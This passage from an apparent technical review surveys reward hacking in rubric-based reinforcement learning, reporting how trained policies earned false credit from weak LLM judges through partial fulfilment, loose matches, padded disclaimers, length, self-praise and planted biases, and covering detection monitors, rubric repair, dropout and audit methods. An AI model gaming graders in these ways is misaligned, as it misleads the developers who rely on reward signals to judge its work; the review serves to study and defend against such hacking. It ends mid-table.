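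Suppose the judge gives the bicarbonate answer 0.9 for its explanation but only 0.1 for recommending the safe dose. With a strong dependency, the adjusted score for the explanation is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. The explanation contributes 1.0 point to the weighted sum instead of 3.6.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models and averaged their results on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

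| Way of combining the criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the dependencies into the criteria and then summing as usual gave an average of 70.2 across the two models, compared with 66.5 for the original sum and 73.3 for GEAR. Rewording the criteria can therefore provide about half of GEAR's improvement over the original sum. The dependency graph also has to be correct, since randomly rearranging the dependencies gave 55.8 on the medical benchmark, slightly worse than the sum's 56.7.

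The strict rule did worse than the sum, which seems to contradict the benefit of grouping criteria that must all hold. One likely reason is that the strict rule uses separate verdicts, so a single mistake by the judge removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it. With grouped criteria, the judge gives one verdict on the whole group and can overlook a borderline detail. The tests also differ. The benchmarks Lv and colleagues used give higher scores to answers that meet many criteria, so they could miss an improvement in appropriateness.

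GEAR removed 96.5% of the credit that criteria had earned despite a failed prerequisite, but it also removed some deserved credit. In 300 cases labelled by people, it kept 65% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites held, compared with 23% under the strict rule. People compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing their source, and preferred GEAR's answers to those from the summed score in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, and were not experts checking the facts.

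## How do trained models exploit each kind of scoring?

When a policy's reward rises but its answers don't improve, the judge is rewarding the wrong features of those answers. Which features it rewards depends on how it scores them.

If individual criteria drive the score, false credit should occur mostly on criteria that an answer can easily appear to meet. In the emergency example, a policy might get credit for A by mentioning emergency care without recommending it, or by suggesting a doctor's appointment next week. It might also get credit for a list of warning signs by naming only one. Neither change would affect its score for plain language.

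If an overall impression drives the score, greater length, polish or confidence should raise scores on unrelated criteria together. A policy that learned to sound authoritative would score higher on those criteria even if its advice stayed the same.

A longer answer may score higher because it addresses more of the rubric's criteria. The higher score suggests a halo effect only if the extra text also raises scores on criteria it doesn't address.

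### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Scale AI published in May 2026, compared two judges in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

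Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy, according to its training judge. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, N_{ij}\, U_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, N_{ij}}$$

The exploitation rate is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge gives it credit now but did not 25 steps earlier. For example, if the judge newly credits A (weight 5) and B (weight 3), and the panel unanimously rejects only A, the exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

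| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine under the weak judge, so the problem wasn't limited to small policies.

The exploitation rate can rise even if false credit isn't growing. Once a policy stops improving, it earns little new legitimate credit, so the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge also got worse after step 200. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by that step, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

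The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of medical answers, the researchers compared the judges with human experts, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of what was counted as exploitation of the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes.

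### Where the false credit fell

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types:

| Type | What the judge accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fulfilment | Only some parts of a requirement | 36.0% |
| Implicit content | A point the answer never stated, or stated without the required support | 34.6% |
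| Loose match | A related idea, or just the right topic, instead of the specific claim | 29.4% |

The most common error, at 32.9% of all cases, was giving credit for a two-part requirement when only one part was met. In another 21.1%, the judge gave credit for the right topic without the right claim. The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training.

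These errors are expected if individual criteria drive the score. However, the analysis could hardly have found a halo effect, because the researchers asked GPT-5.4 which requirement the judge had failed to enforce. If the judge had accepted a half-met requirement because the answer was polished, the explanation would still have listed only the half-met requirement. A better test would check whether false credits on unrelated criteria tend to occur in the same answers, which the study doesn't report.

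The judges also scored all the criteria in one call, which allows both rubric interference and a halo effect. In a check on medical answers, judging each criterion separately changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. This is limited reassurance, because a halo effect can remain even when criteria are judged separately.

Another experiment suggests that part of the false credit came from something more general than tricks for individual criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but tested them on prompts and criteria not used in training. As Qwen3-8B trained on medical rubrics, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's score and that of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grew from 29 to 44 percentage points on HealthBench's hard subset. The policy had never trained on those criteria, so it can't have learned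 tricks specific to them.

By step 600, the science policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit. GPT-4o-mini marked 89.5% of the criteria as met, while Claude marked 46.0%. A halo effect would explain why such answers gained credit on new criteria, but so would a habit of touching on every likely topic, if the judge accepts loose matches. Rescoring the answers with the headings and empty lists removed but all the factual content kept would help separate the two explanations.

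### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. In the medical experiment with the strong judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

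| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Although these judges had no rubric, their prompt listed the first five qualities in the table and told them to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. That preference favours the untrained model's shorter answers and may explain some of the reversal. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain this way.

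The researchers suspect that the rubrics gave too much weight to what an answer includes and too little to the faults it avoids. In 500 medical rubrics, presence criteria, which reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to be free of faults, such as false statements, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

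The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, longer answers met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but no more absence criteria (−0.01). If length had simply impressed the judges, longer answers should have met more criteria of both kinds. This counts against a strong halo effect but doesn't rule out a weak one. Longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong, so they should fail absence criteria more often, and a favourable impression could have hidden those failures.

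The imbalance is a plausible cause, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the weights. They note that the effects were smaller on HealthBench, where absence criteria have 22.5% of the weight. That weighting can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less there, since the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges giving those ratings didn't see them. The method of combining verdicts also matters. In the ProRubric experiments, changing it reduced the damage while the criteria's requirements stayed the same.

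Some criteria reward wrong answers. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. One model's rubric gave credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of evidence proved that the drug had no effect. An answer with that figure scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36. The judge applied the rubric correctly, so a better judge would not have prevented the error.

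Another model then read each rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it. On 150 questions, 8% to 26% of these answers made unsupported claims and still scored at least as high as an honest answer, depending on which model had written the rubrics. On 45 questions chosen for difficulty, the rate was at least 36% for generated rubrics and zero for rubrics that followed the evidence. The exact rates are uncertain because, for one set of answers and scores, changing only the model that checked for unsupported claims moved the rate between 33.3% and 75.6%. Qin and colleagues also didn't train a policy, so their results show which weaknesses exist but not which ones a policy would learn to exploit.

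### Biases planted in a judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which features of an answer sway the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to the reward:

$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

R_clean is an ordinary rubric score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus, α, was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were certain words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the combined reward and tracked its two parts separately.

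CHERRL is the closest available test of hacking through an overall impression, because its bonus raises the whole score whatever the criteria require. But a real halo effect works by turning failed criteria into passes. If it turns a share h of the failed weight into passes, an answer that deserves a score of R gains h(1 − R). With h = 0.5, a polished answer that deserves 0.2 gains 0.4, while one that deserves 0.9 gains only 0.05. A halo effect therefore narrows the gap between good and bad answers, whereas CHERRL's bonus leaves it unchanged.

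The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. The two exceptions were friendly closings in VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and the fixed format in HealthBench. Each feature is rare in the type of answer its dataset calls for.

To explain why some biases took longer to find, the researchers measured how often each feature occurred in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They used an odds ratio:

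$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}\,(1 - p_{\text{other}})}{p_{\text{other}}\,(1 - p_{\text{good}})}$$

Here p_good is the share of good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) that have the feature, and p_other is the share of other answers that have it. If 20% of good answers and 30% of the others contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.58. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

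| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies learned features earlier when those features accompanied good answers, probably because training that reinforces good answers also reinforces whatever else they contain. Six training runs are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, a policy should learn polish early, since good answers are often polished.

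After that, a habit spread faster if the model could produce it easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time, except with the fixed format, which it managed 66% of the time and which was also the slowest to spread. A smaller bonus only delayed the hacking. For certain words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

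Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy trained with this bias scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a planted bias and 42.8 for the untrained model. This damage might not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise from VerInstruct scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained on the same data without the bias.

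A policy must also produce a type of flawed answer before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) ranks 14 types of empty or formulaic answer by multiplying how often the policy produced each type by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 of the main training runs in which hacking occurred, the policy first exploited the type with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted only six of the 12. Hacking occurred only on hard problems, where few answers in a group earn any reward, so a wrongly accepted answer gets a large advantage.

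The judges in that study compared mathematics answers with a reference and didn't use rubrics. The flaws were so rare in the original policy that Lyu and colleagues had to train it to produce them before the experiment. If the result carries over to rubrics, a policy may first exploit a criterion other than the one the judge applies worst.

### Stronger judges and repaired rubrics

A stronger judge mainly prevents false credit on particular criteria. In the Scale AI study, it cut false credit to about a seventh. It may also reduce halo, but the study didn't measure that. Rubric-free ratings still fell with the strong judge, though by less than half as much as with the weak one. A stronger judge can't penalize faults the rubric doesn't mention. It also costs more. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

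Developers can look for gaps in the rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method in which language models look for flaws in each rubric and fix them, for up to seven rounds. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact.

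Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Repair lengthened the rubrics only slightly, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the method described possible defects without writing out the bad answers.

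Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that adjusted for length or style. This suggests their advantage didn't come only from writing longer or more heavily formatted answers, but the researchers didn't measure false credit during training.

RubricArmor addresses missing and vague criteria, which matter most if individual criteria determine the score. If the judge passes a bad answer on a clear criterion because the answer is polished (a halo effect), RubricArmor will rewrite the criterion, even though the judge made the error.

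### Dropping criteria at random

The method that gives *Rubric Dropout* its name leaves the rubric as written but ignores a random part of it at each training step:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

Here m_j is 1 if criterion j counts at that step and 0 if it doesn't. The same criteria count for every answer in a group, so the answers' rewards remain comparable. The judge still scores every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

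On average, dropping a share f of the criteria doesn't change which answers lead their group, but it makes some leads less reliable. If p_j is the share of the group that meets criterion j, the variance that dropout adds to answer i's lead, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2 (z_{ij} - p_j)^2$$

Suppose an answer leads the group average by 5 points, and training randomly drops half of the criteria. The lead then has a standard deviation of 2.5 points if it comes entirely from one criterion, but 1.1 points if five criteria contribute 1 point each. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

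The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over steps 400 to 600. False credit is the share of criteria that the training judge passed and Claude rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: Claude's score | Medicine: false credit | Science: Claude's score | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

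The gain in science is substantial, but the gain in medicine could be due to chance. The researchers ran one medical setting twice, with a 4-billion-parameter policy and half of the criteria dropped, and got scores of 26.2% and 23.1%. Without dropout, the same policy scored 23.2%.

Dropout slows the decline late in training more than it improves the best policy. Without dropout, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, both higher than the late averages with dropout. A developer who stopped at the peak would therefore have done better than one who used dropout and kept training.

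Dropout should not remove a halo effect, because if a good impression makes the judge pass every criterion, the answer scores 1 whichever criteria remain. The improvement in science therefore suggests that some of the hacking there targeted particular criteria. Most of the false credit remained with dropout, and a halo effect could account for part of it.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates, because one copy can still reward a trick after the other is dropped. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant that groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group together raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Grouping by wording wouldn't address a halo effect, which links unrelated criteria.

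Concentrating the reward on fewer criteria had the opposite effect. The researchers tested this with a simplified version of Tyagi and colleagues' method, described earlier, which gives more weight to criteria with varied verdicts. The medical policy's late score was 27.0%, lower than with no intervention, and its false credit was 42.2%, the highest of all.

### Knowing when to stop

The training judge's own scores are a poor guide to when training should end. In the Scale AI study, the reward kept rising until the end or close to it, even after the panel's scores had begun to fall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap:

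$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\ell(o_{ik} \mid x_i) - \ell(o_{ik} \mid x_i, C_i)\right]$$

For each of 300 prompts, the policy is given the prompt's rubric and writes 10 answers. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability that the policy assigns to each token of an answer, with and without the rubric in its context. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap rises towards zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it.

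Those answers are a useful target because models follow a rubric well when they can read it. The panel gave the untrained medical model's answers 0.75 when the model had the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy never scored above 0.38 during training with the weak judge.

In all four training runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and the two measures correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. In tests with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward. Following the training judge meant stopping late, but this still lost only 0.45% to 1.81%.

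The signal could in principle reveal hacking through either criteria or impressions because it doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts, though it still depends on the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained medical model.

Wang and colleagues instead built an agent that reads the training log and looks for habits that become more common over time. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the bias the researchers planted. In all six runs with hacking, it placed the start of the hacking within the researchers' estimated range or no more than six steps outside it. A simpler monitor, which examined samples from each stage separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because the agent compares whole answers across training, it is well suited to detecting hacking that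 works through an overall impression. But the planted habits were easy to recognize and count, and a gradual increase in polish or confidence would be harder to detect.

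## How can a rubric-based reward model be audited?

Suppose a log shows that an answer to the emergency question met criteria A, B and C and earned a reward of 1.0. If the judge based each verdict on its own criterion, an auditor can conclude that the answer tells the user to seek emergency care, names warning signs and uses plain language, and can predict that the reward would fall to 0.5 without the emergency advice. If the judge based all three verdicts on an overall impression, they only record three times that the answer made a good impression, and the answer may not mention emergency care at all.

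Detailed explanations in a reward model's log don't show whether individual criteria or an overall impression set the score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had two versions of Mistral-Small score 300 research proposals. The newer version gave 93% of them the same overall score, although it wrote a different, plausible and specific explanation for each. When asked only to list defects, it still found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones.

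A judge can also reach a verdict first and explain it afterward. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, changed the labels that accompanied a text and found that judges often rationalized their verdicts to fit the new labels. They tested only summaries and gave no confidence intervals.

### Checking verdicts against human labels

An audit should start by having people label a sample of answers on each criterion, without seeing the judge's verdicts. An overall impression can bias people's labels too, so it helps if different people label different criteria.

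Checking only total scores would miss many wrong verdicts on individual criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers hand-checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers. They agreed with 90.9% of the verdicts, weighted by importance, but with 96.0% of GPT-4o's preferences between paired answers, because a wrong verdict often leaves the better answer with the higher score.

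The audit sample needs enough good answers as well as bad ones. One model-written rubric that Asgari and colleagues tested caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a sample where 90% of the reports are flawed, but 52% on one where half are.

The auditor should therefore report two error rates for each criterion. The false-accept rate is how often the judge passes answers that fail the criterion, and the false-reject rate is how often it fails answers that meet the criterion. The judge that Zhu tested accepted 10.4% of unmet criteria but rejected only 0.1% of met ones. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

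Published figures don't always use these denominators. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a weak judge's false positives as 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science, and its false negatives as 6.8% and 4.4%. In each field, the two figures add up to the judge's total disagreement with a panel of stronger models, so they are shares of all verdicts and can't be compared directly with Zhu's rates.

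The two kinds of error do different damage in training. A false accept rewards the policy for something it didn't do, while a false reject withholds reward for a real improvement. Together they determine the reward gain defined earlier:

$$\Delta_j = 1 - \text{false-reject rate}_j - \text{false-accept rate}_j$$

Zhu's judge has a gain of about 0.90. Swapping its two rates would not change the gain, but would leave a policy far fewer errors to exploit.

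With labels, an auditor can also check whether errors on different criteria tend to occur in the same answers. In Zhu's data, the number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72. It would have been 0.59 if errors on each criterion had occurred independently at that criterion's own rate. Halo could cause such clustering, but so could answers that are hard to interpret. If the clusters occur mainly in polished answers, halo becomes more likely.

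### Changing what the judge sees

The next step is to judge the same answers in isolated and joint mode, repeating each mode to measure random variation. Any disagreement between the modes beyond this variation is rubric interference. Comparing each mode's judgments with the human labels then shows which mode is more accurate.

After that, the auditor can score each answer against a rubric from another prompt. This needs little labelling, because answers should usually fail criteria written for a different prompt. For example, an answer about chest pain should fail "recommends about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate", so a pass is a false accept. If polished answers get more false accepts than plain ones, a halo effect is a likely explanation. Swapping rubrics also avoids the negations that complicated the reversed criteria in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*.

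The auditor should leave out criteria that almost any answer could meet, such as "uses plain language", and criteria that only prohibit a fault. The other prompt should be fairly similar, perhaps about a different medical emergency, because even a poor judge may notice that a rubric is about the wrong subject. The test also works for a single overall score, which should be near the bottom of the scale.

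In a related test, Zhang and Yang added a list of another proposal's defects. Although this criticism didn't apply, it lowered the scores of sound proposals by 0.95 points for Qwen 3.5 and 0.30 points for Qwen 3.6.

The auditor should then edit one property of an answer at a time, such as the emergency advice or the quality of the prose, and record every verdict that changes. Each edit needs a control, such as a paraphrase or the deletion of a similar amount of irrelevant text. Zhang and Yang gave judges extra facts about each proposal, and irrelevant facts affected the scores at least as much as relevant ones. They write that they would have overstated three of their effects without such controls.

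### Comparing judges as training proceeds

A policy's score on its training rubric normally rises during training whether or not its answers improve, so *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also used two rubric-free judges from different model families to rate the answers from 1 to 10. The study argues that reward hacking could not raise these ratings. This claim is too strong, because a policy that has learned to sound authoritative may also impress a rubric-free judge. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies whose answers fooled both the training judge and the separate judge meant to check them.

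Disagreement between judges with and without the rubric is more informative. If the rubric score rises while rubric-free ratings fall, human labels can show whether the rubric judge is giving credit for criteria the answers don't meet or the rubric is missing something. If both rise, people still need to read some of the answers.

Finally, the auditor should repeat these tests on answers from later in training. A judge that is accurate on the untrained model's answers may do much worse once the policy has learned what the judge wrongly accepts, as the rising exploitation rates described earlier suggest. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the share of the physicians' criteria that a judge from the training judge's family passed but DeepSeek failed rose from about a quarter before training on the summed score to nearly half afterwards.

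All the judges should score the same stored answers. When Rao and Callison-Burch checked a trained policy with a second judge, they generated new answers instead of reusing the old ones. The number of perfect scores on 81 prompts rose from 21 to 30 under the training judge, but only from 25 to 26 under the second judge. They acknowledge that the difference could come from the judges or from the new answers.

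### Dividing credit among criteria

An auditor may also want to know how much each criterion affects the score. This is simple with a summed score, because each failed criterion lowers the score by its share of the total weight. Under an all-must-pass rule, an answer that fails three criteria is still rejected if one of them is removed, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the rejection.

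Asgari and colleagues answer this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among contributors. Imagine adding the criteria to an empty rubric one at a time, in random order. Let F be the set of n criteria that the answer fails. The verdict changes from pass to fail when the first member of F arrives, and later members change nothing. Each member is equally likely to arrive first, so its share is

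$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/n & \text{if } j \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The share counts as credit for catching a flawed answer or as blame for wrongly failing a correct one.

In the payroll example, one flawed report leaves out the missing logging. Under the original hand-written rubric it fails only the logging criterion, which gets all the credit. After Claude Opus had revised the rubric four times, the same report failed three criteria:

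- recommends closing the open folder
- reports missing logging on two accounts
- mentions a lesser weakness, such as missing resource locks

Each of the three criteria now gets a third of the credit. A correct report also fails all three, because the task never asked for a recommendation, the second account or the lesser weakness, so each criterion gets a third of the blame for that error. Over all nine reports on this system, each criterion's credit adds up to 1.39 reports and its blame to 1.

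An auditor has to recalculate the shares after each deletion. Deleting any one of the three criteria wouldn't let any flawed report through, because the other two would still catch it, but deleting all three would let through the report with the missing logging. The calculation also assumes that removing a criterion doesn't change the verdicts on the others, which would be false if there were rubric interference.

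Shapley shares show how much each criterion's verdict contributed to the score, but not why the model reached that verdict. In the earlier example of a report that named the wrong storage account, the criterion about public website files received a quarter of the credit, even though its verdict may have resulted from a halo effect.

### Controlling changes to the rubric

Shapley shares show why asking a model to improve a rubric can make it worse. Across 12 series of revisions, models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other criterion caught, and only 2 had wrongly failed a correct report.

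One deleted criterion required the report to mention every other weakness in the inventory. Opus called it "the vague completeness check" and removed it from nearly every rubric. The share of unforeseen omissions that the rubrics caught fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another.

Tests written by the same model did not reveal such problems. In another experiment, a model wrote sample reports and the verdict it expected for each, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 verdicts. The rubric still failed nearly all the correct real reports, because the model had written its samples to its own standard.

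Asgari and colleagues therefore propose treating changes to a rubric like changes to software, which must pass tests before anyone accepts them. Their strongest procedure combines two sets of rules:

- It rejects a deletion or rewrite that would lose a catch no other criterion makes, and an addition or rewrite that would wrongly fail a correct answer.
- It prevents models from deleting or rewriting criteria that came from people or from labelled examples.

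This kept nine of ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality on security systems that had not been used to set up the procedure. Without the second rule, models could still delete the completeness criterion. Each system had only one labelled report with an unforeseen omission, and the procedure did not use a report's own label to determine how to score it. The researchers recommend at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw.

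The procedure worked less well on conversation summaries, where it recovered only about half of the loss. All the judges and revising models were versions of Claude, so other models may make different mistakes.

### Searching for a rubric that predicts a reward model

Some reward models have no rubric to audit. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, a method developed at OpenAI that searches for a rubric whose judgments reproduce a reward model's preferences. The reward model is a classifier trained on human choices between pairs of answers. A separate reasoning model acts as the judge and compares the same pairs using a candidate rubric. The search minimizes

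$$\mathrm{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\mathrm{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\right)\right]$$

Here p is the probability that the first answer is better, according to the reward model (RM) or the judge. If the reward model's probability is 90%, a judge's probability of 90% adds nothing to the average, while a judge's probability of 50% adds 0.37.

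A language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce the rubrics that agreed best with the reward model more often. The prompt for the next round also includes the results of earlier attempts.

Rubrics derived from a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out inconsistencies in those choices. One of the best rubrics rewarded concrete content such as code and lists, even with minor inaccuracies, and a confident tone. A rubric for experts' preferences put more weight on accuracy and short, direct answers.

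A developer can use these descriptions as a warning about what a policy might learn, but they don't establish how the reward model works. At 76% accuracy, the rubric predicts the wrong preference for about one pair in four. Even a perfect match on the test pairs could have more than one explanation. If answers with concrete content are also longer, a rubric that rewards concrete content could predict the preferences of a reward model that responds only to length. Some of the agreement may also come from the judge's own preferences rather than the rubric.

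The search selected rubrics that gave the judge more discretion. For the experts' reward model, early rubrics had elaborate rules for limiting scores, and later ones had explicit weights. The most accurate rubrics dropped most of these rules and weights and let the judge decide how to combine the criteria. A list of criteria can therefore predict preferences well without specifying how to combine them into a score.

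An auditor could edit answers to test whether a criterion in the rubric affects the reward model's score. For example, they could replace a concrete example with general advice of the same length and see whether the reward falls. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how reliably removing an unwanted criterion from a learned rubric would improve a policy trained with that rubric.

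### Reliability figures that describe the sample

The KR-20 example showed that a reliability figure can be almost the same for a judge and for error-free verdicts. Zhu found similar problems with two statistics for pass-or-fail decisions. With pass marks of four to seven criteria out of ten, the judge made the correct decision for 90% to 96% of answers. The dependability index, which depends on how far scores lie from the pass mark, was only 0.52 to 0.74 for the judge and no better for the error-free verdicts, at 0.54 to 0.68.

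Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would keep its result if the rubric contained a different sample of criteria. The error-free verdicts scored 0.75 to 0.85 on it. It is a reasonable way to assess a rubric, but it doesn't measure a judge's mistakes.

Zhu's remedy is to calculate each statistic for the correct labels as well as for the judge's verdicts. If the two results match, the statistic provides little information about the judge. An auditor should also report unusable output. At a pass mark of five, Zhu's judge was correct on 92.8% of the answers it scored, but on only 79.5% of all answers if its 30 unusable outputs count as errors.

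### Failure profiles that follow the judge

An audit often ends with a list of the criteria on which a system does worst. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, tested whether such a list describes the system. They had three models hold 120 conversations each, designed to tempt them into deception, and had the same three models judge all the conversations on ten criteria. The table gives the percentage of conversations that passed every applicable criterion:

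| Judge | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok 4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

All three systems did worst on the criterion about false statements when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and on the criterion about giving in to pressure over several turns when Grok was the judge. A developer who used only one judge could spend time fixing a weakness that would not show up with another.

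The judges disagreed mainly about whether a conversation was deceptive at all. GPT-5.5 gave failing grades to 125 of the 360 conversations, Opus to 68 and Grok to 11. When GPT-5.5 and Opus both failed a conversation, they marked many of the same criteria as violated. This suggests that the judges' standards of evidence differed more than their readings of the criteria.

When GPT-5.5 and Opus gave an overall verdict without the ten criteria, they still disagreed on 20 of GPT-5.5's 120 conversations, even though each passed 84% of them. Similar averages therefore don't show that two judges are interchangeable.

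### Replacing the judge

A developer may replace a judge simply because a newer version is available. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive models in two families. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain in accuracy, and both were between the two smallest models.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before a replacement. Both versions score a set of sound and flawed examples, and the auditor checks for three problems in order:

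| Problem | Warning sign | Action |
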